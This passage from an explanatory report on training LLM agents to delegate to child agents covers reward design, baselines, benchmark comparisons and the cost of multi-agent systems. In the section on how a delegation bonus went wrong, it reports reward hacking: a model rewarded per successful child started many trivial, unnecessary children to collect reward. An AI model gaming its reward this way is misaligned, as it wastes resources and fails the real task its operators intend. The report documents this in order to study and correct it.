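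Reinforcement learning also needs some good behaviour to start from, and a model that has not been trained to delegate may not provide it. Lan and colleagues gave Tongyi DeepResearch, a search model with 30 billion parameters, a delegation tool and a prompt that strongly recommended using it, but the model never used it. Other models delegate too much, as Qwen3-Coder did, or write vague briefs.

### A reward for every agent

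In Recursive Agent Optimization, Gandhi and colleagues train a single model that plays every role in the tree, and they score each agent separately:

reward = own success + λ × (share of its children that succeed)

The weight λ sets how much a parent gains from delegating well. With λ = 0.4, a parent that succeeds and has three successful children out of four gets a reward of 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. If the parent fails with the same children, it gets 0.3.

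A child succeeds if it carries out its brief. In the crafting game, the brief is a list of items, so a program can check the result. For web research and long transcripts, GPT-5-mini judges the child's run. A child that carries out a pointless brief well therefore gets its full reward, while the parent that wrote the brief gets less reward if its own task fails.

For the crafting game and web research, Gandhi and colleagues set λ to 0, so a parent gains from delegating only if doing so makes its own success more likely. In the game's prompt, however, they encourage delegation by calling it "highly recommended" for intermediate items.

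Separate rewards also help the model learn from failed runs. If the root fails every attempt at a hard task, all the attempts score 0 and the model learns nothing from the final result. Its children have smaller tasks, and some may succeed. Because one model plays all the roles, it can also use what it learns as a child when it acts as a root.

### Comparing an agent with other trees

A reward of 1 carries little information on a task that the model always solves, so reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected score, and strengthens the choices in runs that score above it. For a single agent, the baseline can be the average score of other attempts at the same task. A child agent's subtask may have no other attempts to average, because each tree of agents divides the task differently.

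Gandhi and colleagues run eight trees for each task and use a leave-one-out baseline. For any agent in one tree, root or child, the baseline is the average reward of the roots in the other seven. If λ is 0 and three of those seven roots succeed, the baseline is 3/7, or about 0.43. A successful child in the first tree then gets 1 − 0.43 = +0.57 and an unsuccessful one gets −0.43, whether or not their own root succeeded. In the sales example, B2 would get credit for its finding even though the repair failed.

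It may seem wrong to compare a child with roots that had a different and usually harder task. Gandhi and colleagues prove that this does not bias the training. Write ∇ log π for the change to the model's weights that would make a run more likely, and b for the baseline. The trees run independently, so b does not depend on anything in the agent's own tree, and

E[b × ∇ log π] = E[b] × E[∇ log π] = E[b] × 0 = 0

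The last average is zero because the probabilities of all possible runs add up to 1, so making some more likely must make others less likely. Subtracting b therefore leaves the average update unchanged. The proof would fail if the baseline included the reward of the child's own root, because that reward depends partly on what the child did. A baseline taken from harder tasks probably makes individual updates noisier, though, since most children of a well-trained parent will score above it.

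### Weighting the depths

Deep trees have many more children than roots, so without a correction the training would consist mostly of small subtasks. Gandhi and colleagues multiply the contribution of each agent at depth d by

w_d = N / ((D + 1) × N_d)

where N is the total number of agents, N_d the number at depth d, and D the greatest depth. Suppose eight trees contain 8 roots, 40 children and 160 grandchildren, so N = 208 and D = 2:

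| Depth | Agents | Share without weighting | Weight per agent | Share with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (roots) | 8 | 4% | 8.67 | 33% |
| 1 | 40 | 19% | 1.73 | 33% |
| 2 | 160 | 77% | 0.43 | 33% |

Each depth now has the same total weight. This matters because the roots make decisions that shape the rest of the tree and also have to combine the reports.

Gandhi and colleagues measured the effect of both ideas by training four versions for 100 updates each on medium-difficulty tasks in the crafting game. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each version completed.

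| Reward given to a child | With weighting | Without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Its own result | 89 | 75 |
| The root's result | 79 | 61 |

Giving every child the root's result lowers performance by 10 points with weighting and 14 without. This is good evidence that credit assignment matters, at least in a game where a program can check exactly whether a child succeeded.

### How a bonus for delegating went wrong

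In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues set λ to 0.4 and compared a bonus based on the share of children that succeeded with one based on the number that succeeded. When the bonus depended on the number, the model started more and more children on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Training slowed, and the success rate fell sharply after 40 updates.

If every successful child adds 0.4 to its parent's reward, a parent that fails its own task but starts ten trivial children collects 4.0, four times the reward for completing its own task. A bonus based on the share of children that succeed can never exceed 0.4, and training with it stayed stable. However, a parent can still collect the full 0.4 by starting a single trivial child. Setting the bonus weight λ to 0 removes that incentive, but then nothing encourages a model that never delegates to try it.

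### Three tests against a trained single agent

Gandhi and colleagues compared their recursive agents with single agents that they had also trained by reinforcement learning, using three kinds of task:

- TextCraft-Synth is the crafting game. Training used only medium-difficulty tasks.
- Oolong-Real asks questions about transcripts of 55,000 to 175,000 tokens. During training, no agent could hold more than 32,000 tokens in its context.
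- DeepDive asks questions that need a chain of web searches.

The table gives success rates in percent for the game and DeepDive, and the average reward for Oolong-Real. Times and token counts cover only tasks on which both agents succeeded or, for Oolong-Real, scored above zero.

| Test | Score, single | Score, recursive | Time with recursion | Tokens, single | Tokens, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
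| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks | 20 | 88 | 2.5 times faster | 8.6 million | 1.2 million |
| Oolong-Real | 0.203 | 0.320 | 14 times slower | 15,000 | 325,000 |
| DeepDive | 24 | 40 | 18 times slower | 20,000 | 561,000 |

Much of the difference in speed between the game and DeepDive comes from how many children ran at the same time. In the game, the agents made 83.9% of their calls to children in parallel, since they can craft many ingredients independently. On hard tasks they took 2.8 times as many steps as the single agent but finished in 73 seconds instead of 180. In DeepDive, where each search depends on the last, only 1.6% of the calls were parallel. The recursive agent took 121 steps and the single agent 5, and because so few calls ran in parallel, the extra steps added almost directly to the running time.

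The recursive agent was slow on Oolong-Real for a different reason: its children read the text in pieces. The single agent had learned in training not to print the text, so it searched for keywords with short programs, which is fast but inaccurate. Between about the 40th and 80th updates, the recursive agent began printing the whole transcript in the root's context, which filled the window. It later returned to dividing the text.

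The result for the game is the strongest of the three. With only 8,000 tokens of context, the recursive agent completed 88% of the hard tasks, while the single agent completed none. Repeated attempts did not make up for the lack of delegation. Gandhi and colleagues gave the single agent with the larger context up to 25 attempts per task and counted a success if any attempt worked. It completed at most 48% of the hard tasks while using about twice as many steps as the recursive agent. On Oolong-Real, the best of 25 attempts averaged 0.291, still below 0.320, even assuming a perfect judge picked the best attempt.

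The results for DeepDive are less certain. The test had 50 questions, so the 16-point gap amounts to eight questions, and part of it could be chance. The recursive agent also used 28 times as many tokens on questions that both agents solved. Gandhi and colleagues did not test repeated attempts on DeepDive, so the gain may come from more searching as much as from delegation. None of the three tests includes an agent working alone that was trained to use compaction, which would be the natural comparison on Oolong-Real.

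On the crafting game, the recursive run uses fewer tokens than the single agent but could cost more. Almost all of the single agent's 8.6 million tokens are earlier text that it rereads on each turn. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, and if the provider had stored all the repeated text, the single agent's run would cost about $2.77. The recursive run would cost about $4.58, because it reads 188,000 tokens of new text instead of about 1,000 and writes 72,000 instead of 26,000.

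Gandhi and colleagues also tried a much easier task, finding the one email that answers a question. The recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up, and delegation gave no advantage once both could do the task.

All the models with a stated size were small, from 4 billion parameters for DeepDive to 30 billion for Oolong-Real, and Gandhi and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of task. They do not know whether a model trained to delegate crafting would delegate web research any better. Most of the subtasks were also smaller versions of the parent's task, whereas a software project needs child agents for different jobs, such as finding a bug and testing the repair. The time and computation needed for training could be another obstacle, since each update used 128 complete trees, eight for each of 16 tasks. It is unclear how to train on tasks where a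 single tree runs for days.

### Kimi K2.5: train the root, freeze the children

Moonshot AI avoided much of the credit assignment problem by training only the root agent. According to *Kimi K2.5*, the children came from an earlier, fixed version of the model, and the training treated their reports like the output of any other tool. A wrong report therefore couldn't cause a wrong update to the child. Moonshot AI used small models as children at first and larger ones later, which saved compute.

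The reward for the root had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × parallel + λ₂ × finish + performance

The performance term scores the final result. The parallel term rewards the root for starting children, because otherwise it tended to end up doing everything itself, which Moonshot AI calls "serial collapse". The finish term rewards the share of subtasks that the children complete, to stop the root from starting many children without dividing the task sensibly. Moonshot AI gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on the parallel and finish terms, to zero, so that only the result counted by the end of training.

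Gandhi and colleagues' experiment illustrates a problem with rewarding delegation. A bonus for starting child agents gets a reluctant model to try delegating, but a permanent bonus can teach it to start useless children. Fading the bonus out still gets the model to try delegating, and should keep it from learning to start useless children. The reward for finishing subtasks would not be enough by itself, since trivial subtasks are easy to finish.

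Moonshot AI chose training tasks that one agent could hardly finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The tasks did not include instructions to delegate. Moonshot AI limited the critical steps, meaning the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence, rather than the total number of steps. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training.

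K2.5 scored 78.4% on BrowseComp with child agents and 60.6% alone. The corresponding scores were 79.0% and 72.7% on WideSearch, and 58.3% and 41.6% on an internal benchmark. The internal benchmark's tasks were chosen to suit parallel work, so its scores are weak evidence of how child agents affect performance on other tasks.

The gain on BrowseComp also depends heavily on the baseline. Delegation scored 17.8 points higher than a single agent that was counted as failing whenever its context overflowed. When the single agent could discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, and the gain fell to 3.5 points. Even that comparison does not equalize the amount of work. The root agent could take 15 steps and each child 100, so a run with ten children could take 1,015 steps.

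Moonshot AI did not report how K2.5 would have done with child agents before this training. Its scores show that a model trained to delegate does better with child agents than alone, but not how much of that benefit came from the training. Outsiders would also find the training's effect hard to check. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial example of this kind of training, but finds too little detail to reproduce it.

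Freezing the children also prevents them from learning to write reports that suit the root, and K2.5's children could not delegate further. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only the root but assigns credit to its decisions more finely. During training, it branches the run at a decision and compares several continuations from that point. This shows more directly which decision helped, but every branch requires extra runs. The reward combines the result, the cost, and whether the plan is complete enough to carry out.

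### Later Kimi models

Kimi K2.6 can use up to 300 child agents and 4,000 steps, up from 100 and 1,500 for K2.5, according to Kimi's announcement of the model. Moonshot AI has not published any changes to the training, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* still calls the method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning.

On BrowseComp, K2.6 scored 86.3% with child agents and 83.2% as a single agent that discarded its history when necessary. This gap of 3.1 points is close to K2.5's 3.5, so the single agent improved about as much between the two models as the system with child agents did. Tripling the permitted number of children did not visibly increase the advantage of delegating on this benchmark. *Kimi K3* (2026) then introduced a context window of one million tokens, about four times what K2.5 had in its tests. A single agent with that window should need to discard its history less often,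 so the earlier comparisons are a poor guide to K3.

### SearchSwarm: imitating good runs

Lan and colleagues made SearchSwarm by training Tongyi DeepResearch with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The examples came from runs in which other models answered research questions in the team's harness, which has detailed rules for briefs. The team trained only on the text those models wrote, leaving out search results and other tool outputs, so SearchSwarm learned how to act rather than what the web pages contained.

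Some runs used the same model as parent and child, and the researchers kept examples of both roles. In others, a strong model directed weaker children, and the researchers kept only the parent's side. They reasoned that unreliable reports from the children would force the parent to divide the work more carefully and check the results more strictly.

They assigned credit crudely, keeping a parent's run only if its final answer was right and a child's run only if its parent's was kept. This discarded good searches when the final answer was wrong and could keep poor searches as training examples when it was right. They also filtered out runs that repeated identical calls, invented sources or misused tools.

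The table shows SearchSwarm's scores (in percent) alongside those of Tongyi DeepResearch and the best other model of the same size in Lan and colleagues' comparison.

| Benchmark | Before training | SearchSwarm | Best rival of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 43.4 | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (in Chinese) | 46.7 | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 70.9 | 82.5 | 80.3 |
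| xbench-DeepSearch | 75.0 | 80.8 | 78.0 |

The training clearly worked, but the last column weakens the case for delegation in particular. The rival on the first three benchmarks is MiroThinker-1.7-mini, which manages its context differently. SearchSwarm's lead on BrowseComp is two or three questions out of 1,266.

SearchSwarm learned the division of labour that Lan and colleagues wanted. On BrowseComp, more than 70% of the root agent's tool calls were calls to child agents, and the children did most of the searching. When the root used other tools itself, it opened pages more often than it searched, mostly to check the sources its children had cited. It usually made three to five calls to children on questions it answered correctly, and often many more on questions it got wrong, presumably because those were harder.

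Some of what the model learned carried over to writing long research reports. It averaged 64.2 on four benchmarks of such reports, up from 50.0 for Tongyi DeepResearch, although the training examples contained only questions with short answers. The same training also worked on Qwen3-30B, which had not been specialized in web research and then scored 66.5% on 200 BrowseComp questions.

### Context-Folding and AsyncThink

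Two methods from 2025 also trained parents and children together by reinforcement learning. In Context-Folding, by Weiwei Sun and colleagues, an agent branches off to do a subtask, then removes the branch from its context and keeps only a short summary of the outcome. The branches run one at a time. In AsyncThink, an organizer hands parts of a problem to workers that can run in parallel. Gandhi and colleagues count Context-Folding, but not AsyncThink, as tested on realistic agent tasks. AsyncThink was tested on mathematics and Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine numbers to reach a target.

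| Method | Agents trained | What the model learns from | Levels of delegation | Parallel children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Agent Optimization | Root and children | A reward for each agent | Up to 6 in training | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Root | The final result and temporary bonuses | 1 | Yes |
| SearchSwarm | Root and children | Examples of successful runs | 1 | Yes |
| Context-Folding | Root and children | Reinforcement learning | 1 | No |
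| AsyncThink | Root and children | Reinforcement learning | 1 | Yes |

Only Recursive Agent Optimization trained agents to delegate more than one level deep, so it is the main evidence that training can make deeper delegation work on agent tasks. But its deepest delegation trees come from a crafting game whose recipes already show how to divide the work.

### What training adds to prompting

To separate the effect of training from that of the harness, an experiment needs the same model in four conditions: before and after training, with and without the delegation tool. Lan and colleagues come closest. These are their BrowseComp scores in percent:

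| | Without the delegation tool | With the delegation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.5 | about 43.4 |
| After training | 52.0 | 68.1 |

Before training, the model never called the tool, so having it made no difference, and Lan and colleagues used the untrained model's published score for that condition. After training, the tool added about 16 points. But training also added 8.5 points without the tool, roughly a third of the total gain, so the examples taught the model to search better in general. The scores with and without the tool are not strictly comparable, because those without it come from 200 questions and the others from the full benchmark. The trained model without the tool also had to fit everything into one context, with no compaction, so some of the 16 points might be achievable without child agents.

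Delegation does not always require explicit training. Lan and colleagues' harness improved DeepSeek V3.2 by 10 points with no training, and the model called child agents more often under the full instructions. Their conclusion that the harness alone is not enough and explicit training is required holds for Tongyi DeepResearch, a much smaller model. It ignored the delegation tool, possibly because its developers had trained it to do its research alone.

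A capable general model can therefore get part of the benefit from a good prompt. Training seems to matter most for small models and for models that strongly tend to work alone. It is unknown how much training would add to the strongest current models. In their comparison of systems, Gandhi and colleagues list whether each system's models were trained to delegate with reinforcement learning, and they put question marks for Claude Code and Codex.

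Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that trained coordination would replace prompts that fix the roles and number of agents in advance. It compared such prompts to "let's think step by step", which users once added to improve reasoning but later models made unnecessary. Kimi K2.5 partly fits the prediction, since its root agent decides how many children to start and what each should do.

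Developers still use prompts to guide delegation in trained models. SearchSwarm runs with pages of instructions on when and how to delegate. In one of Moonshot AI's demonstrations, K2.5 had to build a web page from 24 hours of video game footage in 32 files, and it started one child agent for each file. The model's reasoning shows that it was following a project instruction file, which told it to use parallel child agents for any video of 25 megabytes or more.

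## Results on research, search and planning tasks

Anthropic also relied mainly on prompts to guide delegation in the research system it described in June 2025. Later studies often cite the system's large gain over a single agent, and several examine whether such gains come from dividing the work or from using more tokens.

### Anthropic's research system

The user's question goes to a root agent, which makes a plan and saves it outside its context. Anthropic added this step because the harness cut off any context beyond 200,000 tokens, which could delete the plan. The root then starts three to five children at once, and each child can make three or more tool calls at the same time. This parallelism cut the time for complex questions by up to 90% compared with early versions that ran one search after another. The root reads the children's reports and decides whether to start more children.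 When it has enough material, a separate citation agent uses the documents and the draft to find the source of each claim.

Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 child agents for a simple question, so Anthropic added rules to the prompt for matching effort to the task. A simple factual question gets one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might get two to four children making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can get more than ten children.

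On Anthropic's internal set of research questions, Claude Opus 4 with child agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. The gain appears to be relative, as in a rise from 40% to 76%. Anthropic reports neither score, but a relative gain of this size on a scale ending at 100% would mean the single agent scored at most 52.6%. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The delegating system found the answer by dividing the companies among its children, while the single agent failed to find it with slow, sequential searches.

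### More tokens or a better division of work

Anthropic's single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as a chat, or almost 4 times as many as a single agent. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. The number of agents was not among these three factors, and Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens.

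Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens, and a single agent with four times the token budget might have achieved a good part of it. But the correlation doesn't show whether it would have. A single agent may be unable to use that many tokens productively, because its context fills up or it stops searching too early. If so, dividing the work makes the extra token use possible.

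Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes that in such comparisons a gain counts in favour of several agents only if the single-agent baseline used at least as much of the resource in question. If the baseline does equally well with the same amount or less, there is no gain. Anthropic's comparison does not meet the first condition if its research runs used tokens at the average rates above.

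Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies, which included 123 comparisons where several agents beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of these comparisons, the gain disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine the answers, for example by majority vote. In one of the studies, a single run got 67.0% of answers right on average. Five agents that debated reached 71.5%, but a simple vote among their answers from before the debate reached 74.7%.

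If every agent in a debate receives the same text, their messages cannot add information about the answer, and the debate is just one way to use more computation. In delegated research, children that search the web read different pages, so their reports can give the root information it did not have.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens (the tokens a model writes while reasoning, before it answers). Answering each question required linking several facts in a chain, and the agents had no search tools. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. In the "steps in order" design, a planner divides the question, and each agent passes its result to the next.

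| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Steps in order | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.0 |

With only 100 tokens, the models could hardly reason. At every larger limit, the single agent was the best design or statistically tied for best, and it used far fewer of its allowed tokens. At 10,000 tokens, its lead over debate almost vanished, but it still scored about 3 to 4 points higher than the design that divided the question into subtasks.

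Tran and Kiela also argue on theoretical grounds that passing messages between agents can lose information but cannot add any. Let C be everything a single agent can see and M the messages that agents compute from C. An agent that sees C could compute M and then make the same decision as an agent that sees only M, so the best possible decision from C is at least as good as the best possible decision from M.

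The argument assumes that one agent can hold all of C and use it perfectly. Both assumptions fail when 50 children read more text than fits in one context window. Tran and Kiela tested the second assumption by damaging the text. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential design was clearly better at 70%. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. An agent's failed searches resemble those sentences more than they resemble random tokens, so this result is evidence against expecting delegation to win through cleaner contexts alone. However, a few extra sentences are a mild test compared with the history of a long search.

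On data-analysis tasks, by contrast, *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got better results when it coordinated several agents, though it made 4 to 16 times as many model calls per task. To test whether the extra calls explained the gain, the researchers had the harness reject a single agent's answer until it had made as many calls. This recovered only a small part of the gain, because the agent typically took one quick look at the data and then repeated its answer. On one benchmark, 5% of these runs used the web, compared with 98% of the runs with several agents.

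More calls are therefore not enough if the agent has no plan for using them. Dividing the task prompted the model to investigate several sources. The forced agent received only a neutral message that it had answered too early, so a single agent with good instructions on what to check might close more of the gap.

### Google's comparison of five designs

The largest controlled comparison is from Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used five designs:

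- A single agent took up to 10 steps.
- Three independent agents worked without contact, and the harness joined their answers without comparing them.
- In the centralized design, a root directed three children for up to five rounds and checked their work. Each child could take three steps per round.
- In the decentralized design, three agents debated for three rounds.
- The hybrid design had a root and also let the children exchange messages.

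The current version of the study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a design and one of six benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the relative changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
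| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 31.9 | about 21 |
| WorkBench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9 | 62.1 | about 56 |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2 | 50.6 | 44.4 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Central coordination improved performance on financial analysis by 80.8% relative to a single agent. One child could study regulation and news, another the company's official filings and a third the effects on its operations, and the root combined their findings. A single agent went through the same sources in turn and covered them less thoroughly. On web research, the decentralized design scored 34.7%, slightly better than a single agent, but the centralized design made no difference. The centralized design's three children had far fewer steps than Anthropic's rules would give them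 for complex research, so larger searches might still show a gain.

All four multi-agent designs did worse on PlanCraft, with success rates 39% to 70% lower than the single agent's. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The centralized design gave one child agent the recipe, one the inventory and one the crafting. Only the crafting job was necessary, because every agent could already see the inventory and looking up the recipe took one call.

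Delegation can still help with crafting. In a similar game, Gandhi and colleagues trained recursive agents that did far better on hard tasks than a trained single agent. Their agents could choose whether to delegate, and they delegated the making of whole ingredients, which often took many steps. The Google study instead fixed the number of agents in advance and divided even three-step tasks among them.

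Kim and colleagues gave all the designs the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, but total use seems to have differed. The centralized design succeeded about as often as the single agent overall (46.3% against 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per token, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. A small total budget is therefore unlikely to explain its poor result on PlanCraft, and its gain on financial analysis may partly come from using more tokens.

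The study also estimates how errors grow when agents work together. Compared with a value of 1 for a single agent, the factor was 4.4 for the centralized design, 5.1 for the hybrid, 7.8 for the decentralized and 17.2 for independent agents. These factors estimate the extra work that failures between agents cause, not the number of wrong answers. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, only about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53.4%. The order of the designs is still plausible, because nobody checks an independent agent's work before it enters the final answer. When a root agent checked the reports, the rate at which agents overlooked established facts fell to 8.3%, from between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents.

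### How well the formula predicts

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts success from the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. It explained 37.3% of the variance on configurations left out of the fitting. A version with only the model's ability and the number of tools and agents explained 36.0%, so the single agent's score and the coordination measures added very little. The full formula was better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It picked the best design for 87% of the configurations left out, compared with 20% for a random choice.

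The formula did less well on newer models. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus. The formula predicted that the hybrid design would do best for all three, but the centralized or decentralized design did best each time. It also predicted that each model would score 52.1% alone, but they scored 45%, 36% and 34%.

The study is best known for a simpler rule, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks. In the formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

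0.040 − 0.236 × s

where s is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is positive when s is below 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. The threshold is imprecise because the first number could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.074 to 0.155. With the second number held fixed, that would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

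On the two benchmarks with command-line and software tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four multi-agent designs would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 cases, though each case had only 20 tasks and a margin of error of about 20 points. The three newer models also fit the pattern. The best multi-agent design added 3 points for GPT-5.2, which scored 45% alone, and 14 points for each of the Gemini models. The rule is less reliable for central coordination, which lowered the average on Terminal-Bench even though single agents completed only 34.4% of its tasks.

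The study's claims became more modest between versions. The earlier version, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, January 2026), covered 180 configurations and presented its findings as the first quantitative scaling principles for agents. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

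Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service, with a language model playing the customer. They compared a single agent with a team of three: a root that talked to the customer, a child that used the database and a child that advised on company policy. The three agents shared a limit on the tokens they could write, based on the single agent's use. The study ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. In the main analysis, which covered four of the models, the team scored an average of 28 points lower than the single agent (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent's score in those two cases, while using 5.5 times the single agent's median number of tokens.

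This is good evidence against that particular team, but weaker evidence against the rule. The root planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools. When ordered to change records, the database child failed to carry out the order exactly as written about three quarters of the time. Yang and Shi built a repaired version but did not run it on the full test. A customer conversation is also poorly suited to delegation, as Anthropic's advice on merging child agents suggests.

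Yang and Shi's statistical criticism of the rule matters more. A gain is the team's score minus the single agent's score, so if chance lowers the single agent's score on a test, it also inflates the gain. Gains therefore tend to shrink as the single agent's score rises, even if collaboration has the same effect everywhere. To avoid this, Yang and Shi measured each model's ability on separate tasks, but the result was too uncertain to show whether stronger models gain less.

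### Broad questions and chained questions

Whether a question's lookups depend on each other probably predicts the benefit of delegation better than a fixed threshold does. A broad question consists of many independent lookups, such as finding the board members of 60 companies. If each company takes 4 steps, a single agent needs 240 steps, while 12 children working in parallel need 20 each. In a chained question, each lookup depends on the previous answer. To find the river that runs through the birthplace of a museum's architect, an agent must identify the architect, then the birthplace, then the river. At 4 steps each, this takes 12 steps however many agents are available.

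Going by the descriptions in *AgentFugue* (2026), BrowseComp mostly has chained questions, and WideSearch has broad ones whose answers often fill a table.

Broad questions are hard to answer completely, though they are easy to divide. If an agent gets each entry of a 100-entry table right with 95% probability, it gets the whole table right only 0.6% of the time. *InfoSeeker* (2026) lists WideSearch scores for Kimi K2, an older model. A multi-agent framework raised the model's score for single entries from 54.4 to 61.2, but it raised the share of fully correct tables only from 1.1% to 3.0%. Kimi K2.5's much higher WideSearch scores are presumably also for single entries.

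Delegating systems now do very well on BrowseComp, even though its questions are chained. *Argus* (2026), from MiroMind AI, reached 86.2% in May with 64 agents searching in parallel. A trained agent called the Navigator checks the evidence they return, identifies what is missing and sends out further searches. Over eight benchmarks, the system gained an average of 5.5 points with one searcher and 12.7 points with eight. The first 5.5 points probably come from the Navigator's checks and training, and from any additional searches it requested, since there was no parallel work with only one searcher. The other 7.2 points required more searchers and presumably many more tokens, so both the system's structure and the number of tokens used seem to matter.

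Parallel searches can help with a chained question because a single step may have several leads to follow. In the search for the Australian motorway, for example, three child agents followed different clues, and any one of them could have found the name. The next step depends on that name, but child agents can again check several candidates in parallel.

*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this pattern and scored 89.7% on BrowseComp in October. A planner records which subtasks depend on which others, and it divides a subtask only after the results it needs have arrived. For example, if one subtask has to identify a group of authors, the planner waits for their names before it plans the search through their work. Independent subtasks run at the same time, each with its own group of agents. If the plan fails, the planner makes a new one and keeps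 the evidence that is still valid.

The system scored higher than a single agent running the same model, and 2.45 points higher than a simpler system in which one root agent both planned and delegated. On the full set of 1,266 questions, that 2.45-point lead would be about 31 questions. The scores alone do not show how much of the lead came from better planning rather than more searching.

In *WebSwarm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the parent chooses a subtask and a method for each child. A child with a simple lookup searches by itself. For a chained question, a child alternates between searching for candidates and checking them. For a broad question, it divides the items among its own children. For a list of unknown length, it searches from several angles and merges the results. These methods can be nested, so one row of a table can become a chained search.

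Before dividing a broad question, WebSwarm runs a few quick searches to see how the web organizes the information. If one page already lists most of the answers, the parent starts only a few children to extract them. Otherwise, the parent can divide the work by year, company or event, depending on how the sources are arranged. When many children have similar jobs, a few run first, and the harness tells the others which searches and websites worked so that they don't repeat the first children's mistakes.

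## Results on large software tasks

A root agent can write a useful research report even if its children's findings overlap or leave gaps. Such flaws matter more in software, because the parts of a program call each other and one faulty part can stop the whole program from working. In November 2026, Lyu, Yin and Zhang compared single and delegating agents on whole programs in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* and looked for the causes of the difference. A month earlier, Li and colleagues, whose timing data and seqtk run appear above, had made a broader comparison of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. The two studies' results look quite different, but much of the difference comes from how they ran the agents.

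### Rebuilding a program from its description

Lyu and colleagues drew 30 random tasks from each of two benchmarks. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), the agent receives a written specification of a Python library and builds the library in an empty folder. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a program's documentation and a working copy that it can run but not decompile. Both benchmarks score the result with tests the agent never sees, so the agent has to judge for itself when the program is finished.

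All the runs used Codex. For the delegating runs, the researchers added one sentence to the prompt, which allowed the root to delegate independent parts "when useful" and let it decide how to divide the work. A run ended when the agent declared the program finished, or after four hours. The researchers scored the program as it stood at every five minutes of the run, so they could compare runs with and without delegation at equal time and at equal cost.

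The table shows the average percentage of hidden tests passed and the average cost per task. The costs for the two later models use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they reflect differences in token use, not in price.

| Model and benchmark | Score, single | Score, delegating | Cost, single | Cost, delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7 | 70.6 | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2 | 77.4 | $5.69 | $18.32 |
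| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5 | 71.0 | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5 | 84.2 | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Delegation raised scores by 1.2 to 4.7 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. More than half of the largest gain came from one task, hush, where GPT-6.1 Sol passed 13.0% of the tests alone and 87.7% with child agents. The median gain across tasks was 1.5 points.

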